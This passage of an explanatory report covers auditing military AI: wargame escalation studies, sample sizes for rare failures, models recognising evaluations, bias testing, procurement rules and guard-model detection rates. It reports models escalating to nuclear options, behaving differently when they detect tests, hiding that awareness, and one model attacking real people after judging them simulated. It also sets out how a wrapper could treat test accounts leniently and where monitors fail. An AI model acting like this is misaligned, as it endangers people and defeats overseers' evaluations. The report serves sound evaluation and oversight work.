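| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation's daily score is the sum of its points. One nuclear attack counts as much as 15 acts of posturing, so the same average could describe a nation that postures constantly or one that is usually calm but occasionally launches a nuclear attack. The weights are a matter of judgment, and Rivera and colleagues also reported results under two other scales. An auditor who uses such a score should also publish the number of actions of each kind.

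Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three starting situations, running each combination ten times. All five models escalated at the start. In some runs, the escalation score jumped by more than 50% in a single day, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps. The models are now very old, and Rivera and colleagues called their results a proof of concept, but later researchers have kept using the design.

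### A short prompt that halved the score

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the wargame from its neutral starting situation to see whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. Mistral-7B, a small model with relatively little safety training, played all eight nations. Elbaum and Panter changed either the prompt or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and ran ten simulations under each condition.

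| Condition | Mean escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Reflection on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The most effective prompt told the model to write down private thoughts about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before it chose its actions. This resembles self-critique, except that the model reflects before it answers instead of reviewing a finished draft. On the last day, the average escalation score was 6.5 with this prompt and 11.1 without it. The ten original simulations had about six nuclear actions in total, and the simulations with this prompt had none.

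Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are "premature", because such simple changes had such a large effect. Their results weaken the idea that these models are bound to escalate, since they show that a user can restrain a model. But they don't show that anyone has restrained the one on a classified network.

The results give outsiders another reason to distrust tests of the public version. The new instructions added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. If so few words can more than halve the score, a system prompt that outsiders can't read could make the deployed model much calmer or much more aggressive than the public one. An operator could also delete those instructions by accident in the next update.

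The study is also limited to one small model, which Elbaum and Panter chose because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Larger models may respond differently to the same words. The scoring also doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave up a province without a fight could have scored very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that some escalation is desirable and say the goal should be to match the model's advice to the user's needs.

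A model at a temperature near zero gives almost the same reply each time it receives the same words, but officers phrase their requests differently. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for written advice in a crisis over the Taiwan Strait. Even at temperature zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter most models' advice more than random sampling did. A harness that repeated one wording at low temperature could therefore make the system look much steadier than it is.

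### Asking the same nuclear question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with single questions. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which state the model advised and, in the escalation scenarios, added sentences that increased the pressure. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

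In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The share of responses that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these responses chose the threat. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its responses, and Claude never chose it.

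The five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who typed the same question could therefore receive very different advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 30% of the time in one crisis. A single test run would miss this 70% of the time, and all five runs would miss it 17% of the time.

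A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini's runs agreed with each other most often, on 72% of escalation prompts, but Gemini also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

Some models also chose nuclear options more often under pressure. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The choice of state had a larger effect. The nuclear share averaged 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

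The multiple-choice format let the researchers score so many responses, but the officer's chatbot writes free text. In a smaller check, the researchers added "None of the above" to the list, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all the topics tested, the models mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Jensen and colleagues recommend separate, independent tests for any deployed model that has its own system prompt, documents and tools, as the officer's model does.

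### Crises with many turns

A single question can't show how a model behaves as a crisis develops. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention, and chose an action that didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

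At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini once deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents built into the game escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

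These rates look far worse than those of Jensen and colleagues, partly because a model has many chances to escalate during a game. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, about 28% of 16-turn games would include nuclear use. Payne's games also had winners and losers, which may have encouraged risks that a model advising a real commander would avoid.

Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level only 17% of the time and lost every game. In games with one, it reached that level every time and won 75% of them. The number of games is small, and Payne cautions that he can't fully separate the effect of each deadline from the rest of its scenario. Still, the officer needs her options by evening, so a harness without deadlines could miss the behavior she is most likely to encounter.

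### How many clean runs are enough

Ten runs per condition, as in the two wargame studies, can reveal a large difference in average scores. They are far too few to rule out a rare disaster. Suppose a harness submits the officer's request ten times and every answer is acceptable. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − *p*)^10. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

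(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Elbaum and Panter's de-escalation prompt led to no nuclear actions in ten simulations. This is encouraging, but ten clean runs are compatible with a nuclear action occurring in as many as 26% of such simulations.

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

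For 30 runs or more, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same figures. If one run fails, the total number of runs needed to support a claim that the rate is below 1% rises to about 473. Even 1% may be too high, because a network that handled 10,000 planning requests a month would produce 100 bad answers.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and 300 runs of one crisis provide little evidence about any other. A tester could instead run 30 scenarios ten times each, but if the system always fails in some scenarios and never in others, repeating a scenario adds nothing, and 300 clean runs support a bound of only 9.5%. Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario as the unit of analysis for a similar reason. To get a tighter bound across many kinds of crisis, a tester needs more scenarios as well as more runs.

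### A test of the officer's wrapper

These studies suggest how to test the escalation check on the officer's network. The design and results below are invented.

The tester and the operator first agree in writing on what counts as a failure. Here, an answer fails if it includes, without a warning, an option that raises the risk of war. An answer that includes the missile strike can therefore pass if the warning is clear, because a commander may want to see the full range of options. Two experts score each answer without knowing which checks were on, and the report includes how often they agreed.

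People outside the operator's company write 60 scenarios and keep them hidden, so that nobody can tune the guard model to them. The scenarios involve different states, military balances and deadlines, and they come with realistic intelligence reports for the wrapper to retrieve. In 20 of them, a panel of experts has agreed beforehand that a firm response is justified, for example because the brigade has already crossed the border and opened fire. Each scenario has three wordings, and the harness runs each wording five times. That makes 900 runs for each combination of checks:

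| Checks switched on | Answers that failed | Justified firm options that reached the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 95% |
| Self-critique only | 15% | 93% |
| Guard model only | 10% | 70% |
| Both | 8% | 68% |

The two checks together cut the failure rate from 20% to 8%. If the tester had measured only the complete system, she would have found the 8% rate but couldn't have told whether the checks had lowered it or the model seldom failed even without them.

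Self-critique adds little once the guard model is on. The gap between 10% and 8% could easily be chance even if all 900 runs were independent. The guard model also stops about a quarter of the justified firm options that would otherwise have reached the user. The failure rate doesn't count these blocked options, so a wrapper that blocked every answer would have a failure rate of zero. The report should therefore count blocked answers and refusals separately.

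The tester needs the operator's cooperation to switch the checks off, and she should do it only on test accounts. She needs fewer runs if she records the draft, the revised answer and the guard model's score in each one. A guard model that only blocks or passes an answer doesn't change the text, so she can work out from the score what the user would have seen with the guard on or off. This also removes chance differences between the two sets of answers.

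She also needs an API, which GenAI.mil reportedly lacked, because typing 3,600 requests by hand at two minutes each would take 120 hours.

### When the test version behaves differently

If the integrator's test copy has a threshold of 0.6 and the live network uses 0.7, the live system will block fewer answers than the test copy. Comparing the settings, or the hashes in the attestations, would show the difference.

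Testing the same software that is deployed isn't always enough, as Volkswagen's diesel cars showed. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognized official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. The emissions controls worked fully during the tests, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

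The cars could run identical code in the laboratory and on the road, so comparing hashes would have revealed nothing. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

A wrapper could identify a harness by its account name or by its 3,600 requests in one night, and then apply a stricter threshold to it. The test account could also get a stricter threshold without any intent to deceive, for example if engineers gave it the default settings while commanders had changed everyone else's.

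An auditor could compare the system's behavior in the harness with its behavior in normal use by submitting some of the hidden scenarios through ordinary accounts, at ordinary times, among real requests. If the guard model flagged 80% of bad answers in the harness but only 50% of similar ones on the live network, the auditor would know to look for a difference in how the system treats the two settings. Someone in authority would have to know which requests were fake and keep the answers away from real planners.

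### Models that recognize tests

A language model can recognize a test without anyone programming it to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations came from tests or from real use. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

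This study measured whether models can recognize tests when asked to, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation. But they named the nations after colors, so a current model would probably recognize that the scenario was invented.

A model that recognizes a test might distort the results by giving more cautious advice because it is being graded, or more reckless advice because nobody will die. The evidence on how much behavior changes is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes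 this work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment with a similar implication. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention that it was being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes other research that found both the size and the direction of the effect vary by model. A tester therefore can't correct for the effect with one standard adjustment and has to measure it for the model being tested.

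Reading a model's stated reasoning won't reliably reveal whether it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, reports a UK government test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 often recognized tests and didn't always mention it.

Access to a model's internal workings helps somewhat. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos 5.2, which linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A tester on the officer's network would probably have no access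 to the model's internals.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. It describes a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for believing so. The recommendation also applies to reckless answers in crisis tests, because armed forces hold many exercises and a model might well mistake a real border crisis for another one.

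The tester can check how much the model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test by running some scenarios with and without a line saying that they are a test. If the failure rate changes a lot, she should give less weight to a good result. If it barely changes, the model may behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognized both versions as tests. Basing the scenarios on real requests, with the facts changed, would make them harder to recognize.

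The guard model's detection rate is easier to protect from this problem, because a test with known bad answers doesn't depend on how the officer's chatbot behaves when it detects signs of a test.

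## Testing claims that outputs are checked for bias

A tester can use the same kind of harness to examine a claim that a system checks its outputs for bias, but only if the operator defines "bias." Two vendors could both promise "bias checks" but build tools that look for different things.

### Four meanings of "bias"

| Meaning | What a tester compares | Invented military example |
|---|---|---|
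| Unequal error rates | How often the system is wrong about each group | A vetting tool wrongly flags harmless applicants from one ethnic group more often |
| Unequal treatment of identical cases | Outputs for two cases that differ only in a name or group | The tool flags one applicant and clears another who has the same file |
| Political slant | Answers on questions that divide political parties | A chatbot writes a strong case for one party's budget and a weak one for the other's |
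| Favoring some states | Advice about different countries in the same situation | A model recommends force against one country and talks with another |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a tool vets applicants for interpreter jobs at a base and flags anyone with close relatives abroad. If 10 of 100 harmless applicants from group A have close relatives abroad, and 40 of 100 from group B do, the tool flags harmless applicants from group B four times as often.

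The tool doesn't use an applicant's group, so it treats two applicants the same if their files differ only in group. But it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless applicants in group A and 40% of those in group B.

The vendor could equalize the error rates by flagging only a quarter of the group B applicants with relatives abroad. The tool would then wrongly flag 10% of each group. But it would flag every group A applicant with relatives abroad and clear most group B applicants with identical files. The vendor could truthfully advertise either version as "tested for bias".

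The meaning of "bias" also affects whether a check on outputs can work. A guard model that reads one answer at a time can catch a slur or an openly partisan sentence. It usually can't tell whether the border-crisis officer would have received different advice about another country, because nobody asked for that advice. To find out, the wrapper would have to resend her request with the country changed and compare the two answers, which would at least double the number of model calls. An operator who claims to check every answer for unequal treatment should be able to show that the wrapper does this.

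### The paired test

In a paired test, the tester sends two requests that differ in only one detail, such as a name, group or country, and compares the answers. On the officer's network, the tester could prepare two versions of the armored-brigade crisis, with the brigade belonging to country X in one and country Y in the other.

One pair proves very little, because a model can answer even the same request differently each time. Suppose the tester runs 200 pairs based on many different crises and records whether each answer recommends a missile strike:

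| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same recommendation for both countries | 150 |
| Strike only against X | 40 |
| Strike only against Y | 10 |

If the country made no difference, the 50 mismatched pairs would split roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would happen by chance only about once in 40,000 tests, assuming the pairs are independent. The model recommended a strike against X 15 percentage points more often than against Y. If the split had been 25 to 25, the model would have been just as inconsistent but shown no preference between the countries.

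As in the escalation test, the tester should then repeat the runs with the bias check switched off to see whether the check reduces the difference.

Changing only the country is hard because the wrapper retrieves documents for each request, so a new country name could bring in a completely different set of intelligence reports. The tester has to choose one set of documents in advance and change the names in them, including those of cities, rivers and generals.

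The model's advice can also reflect facts about real countries. If Y has nuclear weapons and X doesn't, more caution toward Y may be good advice. The tester can state such facts in both versions or add pairs of invented countries as a control.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses invented countries this way to test how models analyze conflicts. A model might call the same conduct a "security operation" by one country and an "invasion" by another. The test therefore asks the model to classify an action legally, rate its severity, and defend each side in turn. A second model judges the paired answers. The researchers also reran the judging with the country names hidden, in case the names biased the judge.

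### How models advise different states

Before their nuclear benchmark, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues swapped the countries in test scenarios for *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). Experts wrote 400 scenarios with blanks for the countries, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Filling in the blanks produced 66,473 questions, which the researchers put to seven models in use in late 2024.

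In one scenario, which resembles the officer's crisis, country A has declared its border treaty with country B void, and the disputed land contains important natural resources. The model must advise A either to accept the treaty or to send troops quickly to occupy the area and then negotiate. The pairs included India and Pakistan, and the United States and Mexico. Each country was tested as both A and B.

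When the only choices were force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. Models were also generally less likely to advise China and Russia to intervene abroad. The results changed little when the researchers used only the scenarios that all five countries shared, so the pattern probably doesn't come from giving some countries harder crises.

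It is less clear which country the pattern favors. A model that often advises the United States to use force may overrate American power, or it may be repeating what it learned from accounts of American wars. Either way, an American commander would get more aggressive advice than a Chinese one. Jensen and colleagues emphasize that their scenarios have no correct answers. In the later nuclear benchmark, models chose nuclear options least often when advising the United States, but Jensen and colleagues caution that calling such a difference a bias requires a neutral reference point.

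The choice of model also had a large effect. When threatening force was available as a third option, Llama 3.1 8B chose actual force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger version of the same model. An operator therefore can't assume that the results of a bias test on one version apply to another.

Those models are now long out of date, and all the questions were in English. But later studies of other models have also found differences between states, though not always in the same direction. Chupilkin (*Geopolitical alignment*, 2026) asked four models to rate economic and security policies, each randomly described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated identical policies substantially lower when China or Russia supported them. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was the main exception. The models' explanations often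 treated Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a security risk.

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared four models' positions on United Nations resolutions with states' votes and found a very different result. In this century's votes, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were closer to Russia than to any other permanent member of the Security Council, and all four models were farthest from the United States. GPT-5 supported 96.1% of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and both China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported. Chupilkin suggests that models pick up stated principles common in their training texts, while states often act differently.

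An operator could cite the ratings to show that its model leans toward the West, or the votes to show the opposite. The tester's written agreement with the operator should therefore specify which test will be used as well as what counts as a failure.

In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) tried to supply a neutral reference point. They consider a model unbiased about a country if it describes that country's real behavior accurately, even if this means treating countries differently. In one test, four older models voted as each permanent member of the Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that the Council had not adopted. When voting as the United States, the United Kingdom and France, all four models were more supportive than those countries had been.

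In another test, the researchers falsely told the models that an adopted resolution had been vetoed, and asked which country had probably vetoed it. Three models named Russia most often. GPT-4o-mini named the United States about 60% of the time, so it looked biased toward the United States in the first test and against it in the second.

Choi and colleagues count every veto a model invents as bias against the country the model named. That seems too strict, because Russia vetoes resolutions much more often than the United Kingdom or France, so naming it may be a sensible guess. Deciding what counts as bias therefore involves judgment, even when the reference point is based on official records.

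An operator also needs to know when these preferences can change. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They found that the preferences arose in post-training, and that models from six of the seven developers shifted toward the developer's home country or region. The French model Mistral favored France only when prompted in French.

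If an integrator trains a model further for military work, that training could shift the model's preferences again. A test in English could also miss a preference that appears only when an officer works in another language.

### The "zero bias" claim in court papers

Regulators rarely test a company's claim that its AI is unbiased, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so in a case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. Its website advertised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision had no tests to support this claim. It had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then used technology to create variants of those images.

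IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's public results showed that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth, so a customer who looked up the results could have questioned the claim years earlier.

Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order*, IntelliVision can't claim that its software lacks bias unless it already has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. Qualified people must do the testing objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record the dates, methods and results, how many images and people the tests used, and anything that casts doubt on the results. The commission announced the case in December 2024 and issued the final order in mid-January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

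IntelliVision also had to submit a sworn compliance report after a year, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check on the company. The order generally lasts 20 years and imposes no fine. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the case but declined to define "bias" as unequal error rates. Other definitions might consider the developers' intentions, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference in the world. Because IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, Ferguson held it responsible for supporting every interpretation a reasonable customer might give the claim, including equal error rates.

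By that reasoning, an operator that promised the officer "unbiased" advice would need evidence that the advice is unbiased in several senses. It could instead make a narrower promise, such as "in our paired tests, changing the country changes the recommendation in fewer than 5% of cases".

The FTC also didn't have to prove that every claim was false, because it can act against a claim that a company had no adequate basis for making. Outsiders could apply the same standard to secure deployments. Even if they can't test the officer's system, they can ask the operator when it was tested for bias, how many cases were used, and who ran the tests. An operator that can't answer has no good basis for its claim. Evidence that the claim is false would be harder to get, because no organization publishes test results for classified systems as NIST does for facial recognition.

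### The federal "unbiased AI" rule

Federal agencies now have to consider bias, mainly in the political sense, when they buy language models. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) explains how agencies must apply the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" means models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

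Agencies must ask vendors for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

These documents would reveal little about whether a bias check works. The additional items an agency may request would help an auditor much more. They include the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, for which the memorandum suggests pairs of prompts on political topics, as well as system prompts and the types of output that filters restrict. An agency can also ask a vendor that didn't develop the model to disclose any classifiers, prompts, extra training and filters it has added, so an integrator would, if asked, have to describe much of its wrapper.

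Under OMB memorandum M-26-04, vendors show compliance mainly through documents. The memorandum sets no mandatory test or pass mark and doesn't require an independent tester. Under its terms, agencies should make the relevant requirements material to payment, which could make false statements easier to punish under the False Claims Act. They should also be able to terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

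M-26-04 exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The memo therefore does not cover the officer's classified network. It may cover an unclassified military chatbot used for routine office work, because it applies to the military departments.

The Pentagon added its own requirement in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered the CDAO to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying AI, according to a memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. In October, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders guidance on supporting the two principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). If that guidance applies to classified purchases, it could affect the officer's network more than M-26-04 does.

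The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for many agencies, drafted a standard contract clause that included the principles. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply and let the government suspend a system that failed, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The June draft dropped "commercial efforts" and required contractors to ensure compliance, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains.

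Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the revised draft, and the principles were among the contested parts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then made some changes that industry groups had requested and set October 19 as the effective date (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

There is a good case for requiring vendors to disclose system prompts. A hidden instruction to slant answers would be a serious fault in a model that helps analysts, and asking for the system prompt is an easy way to look for one. M-26-04 tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, so vendors can comply without revealing their most valuable secrets.

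The main objection is that the principles are vague. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, argues that judging contractors on their adherence to them leaves companies open to arbitrary termination. An official might see bias in any answer that contradicts the administration's policies. The March draft of the GSA clause named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma, which is itself a political judgment.

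The Pentagon's version has the same problem. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, criticizes the department for making "model objectivity" a primary standard without defining it. A critic quoted by the R Street Institute asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targeting priorities. The conflicting results on the United Nations and its members suggest the question is serious.

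Agencies could answer much of the criticism by publishing a paired test and a pass mark before they award a contract. Vendors would then know what counts as failure, and officials would have less room to punish answers they dislike. Agencies may need help writing these tests. GAO found in April that the Defense Department and three civilian agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Those lessons could include useful testing requirements.

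M-26-04 doesn't require agencies to publish what vendors disclose, so outsiders might never see the results of a paired test even if an agency obtained them.

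## How well guard models detect bad outputs

Between paired tests, the border-crisis officer's network relies on its guard model to catch bad answers as they appear. Researchers have measured the detection and false-alarm rates of many public guard models, and both rates vary greatly with the kind of text. Nobody seems to have published either rate for a guard model on a classified network.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

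Developers start with a written policy that lists what counts as a bad output. They collect or generate examples that break the policy, along with similar ones that don't, and train a model to tell them apart. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples based on a written "constitution" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Cunningham, Wei et al., *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

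Some guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, sort text into categories that their developers chose in advance. Others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, apply a policy that the operator writes and supplies with each request. An operator worried about escalation would probably need a guard of the second kind, or would have to train its own.

Most guard models are language models that reply with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before replying, the model assigns each possible word a number, with higher numbers for more likely words. Software can convert the difference between the numbers for "unsafe" and "safe" into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the model more strongly favors flagging the output.

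The wrapper then compares the score with a threshold. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested its guard with a threshold of 0.5 for users' prompts and 0.8 for models' responses. The officer's answer scored 0.64, so it would have passed as a response, but the wrapper would have flagged a prompt with the same score.

### What moving the threshold does

Lowering the threshold catches more bad answers and also flags more acceptable ones. Qwen3Guard shows how large the effect can be. It labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator decides whether "controversial" counts as a flag. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested one version both ways on passages of about 256 words:

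| Setting | Bad passages caught | Acceptable passages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: "controversial" counts as a flag | 87.9% | 15.3% |
| Loose: only "unsafe" counts as a flag | 56.5% | 3.6% |

Suppose the officer's network produces 10,000 answers a day and 100 of them are bad. At these rates, the strict setting would catch 88 bad answers and raise about 1,510 false alarms. The loose setting would catch about 57 and raise about 360. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed bad answer does and how many flags the reviewers can read.

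An operator that reports only its guard model's detection rate leaves out how often the guard wrongly flags acceptable content. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives results for two general-purpose models used as guards under user-written policies. GPT-5.2 caught 93.8% of violations, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 65.4%. But the paper's other figures imply that GPT-5.2 also wrongly flagged about 42% of the acceptable examples, compared with 21% for Gemini.

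It is tempting to read the officer's score of 0.64 as a 64% chance that the answer is escalatory. That would be right only if the guard were well calibrated, which means that it is correct 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and so on. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measures this by grouping verdicts by confidence:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)

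Suppose a guard gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It gives another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 right, which is 70%. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

A guard's confidence can differ greatly from its actual accuracy. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that its own small guard had an average calibration error 35.4 points lower than a Qwen3Guard model of the same size, on formats absent from UniGuard's training data, such as records of agents' actions. Since calibration error can't be below zero, Qwen3Guard's confidence must have been off by at least 35 points on average. An operator should therefore choose a threshold by testing it on labeled examples from its own network, because a score of 0.7 can mean different things for different guards and types of data.

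### Rules the guard has not seen before

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples in eight areas, including finance, law and cybersecurity. They based the examples on more than 150 real policies and used language models to write them. The share of bad examples caught depended heavily on both the guard and the subject:

| Guard | Cybersecurity | Finance | Computer code | EU AI Act |
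|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 90.0% | 86.0% | 54.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 75.9% | 60.6% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 79.7% | 53.0% | 37.4% | 27.1% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Microsoft's standard filter was never meant to detect insider trading, which partly explains its result. But a customer told only that "content filtering is on" might not realize this. Overall, the guards were more likely to miss bad examples than to wrongly flag good ones.

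A middling detection rate can also be no better than chance. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 caught 44.6% of the bad finance examples, but only about half of its flags were correct. The test contained roughly equal numbers of good and bad examples, so random guessing would have done about as well. By the same calculation, Granite Guardian 3B wrongly flagged only about 4% of the acceptable finance examples, so its 86% detection rate is far better than chance.

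Some poor results can be improved easily by changing the threshold at which a guard flags a case. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on cases from 20 areas of regulation and company policy, including data protection and healthcare. With their default thresholds, the guards caught only 8% to 22% of violations. The paper then used ten pairs of labeled cases, each with one violation and one acceptable case, to choose a new threshold. Qwen3Guard had already ranked the cases fairly well, and the new threshold raised its F1 from 0.16 to 0.80. F1 is a combined score that is high only if a guard catches most violations and most of its flags are correct.

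The researchers also found a fault that a better threshold can't fix, which they call "rule blindness". Deleting the rule, or replacing it with one from another field, barely changed the detectors' accuracy. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard don't receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does, and it correctly identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

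One test of whether guard models compare rules with facts used sets of four cases, each combining two opposite rules with two situations. Each situation broke one rule and complied with the other, so a guard could get all four cases right only by comparing the rule with the facts. Random guessing would succeed on about 6% of sets. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard succeeded on less than 1%. A general-purpose model got no sets right when it had to answer in one word, but it succeeded on about 74% of a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step. The sample is small, but the result suggests that slower guards that reason first may be worth the delay.

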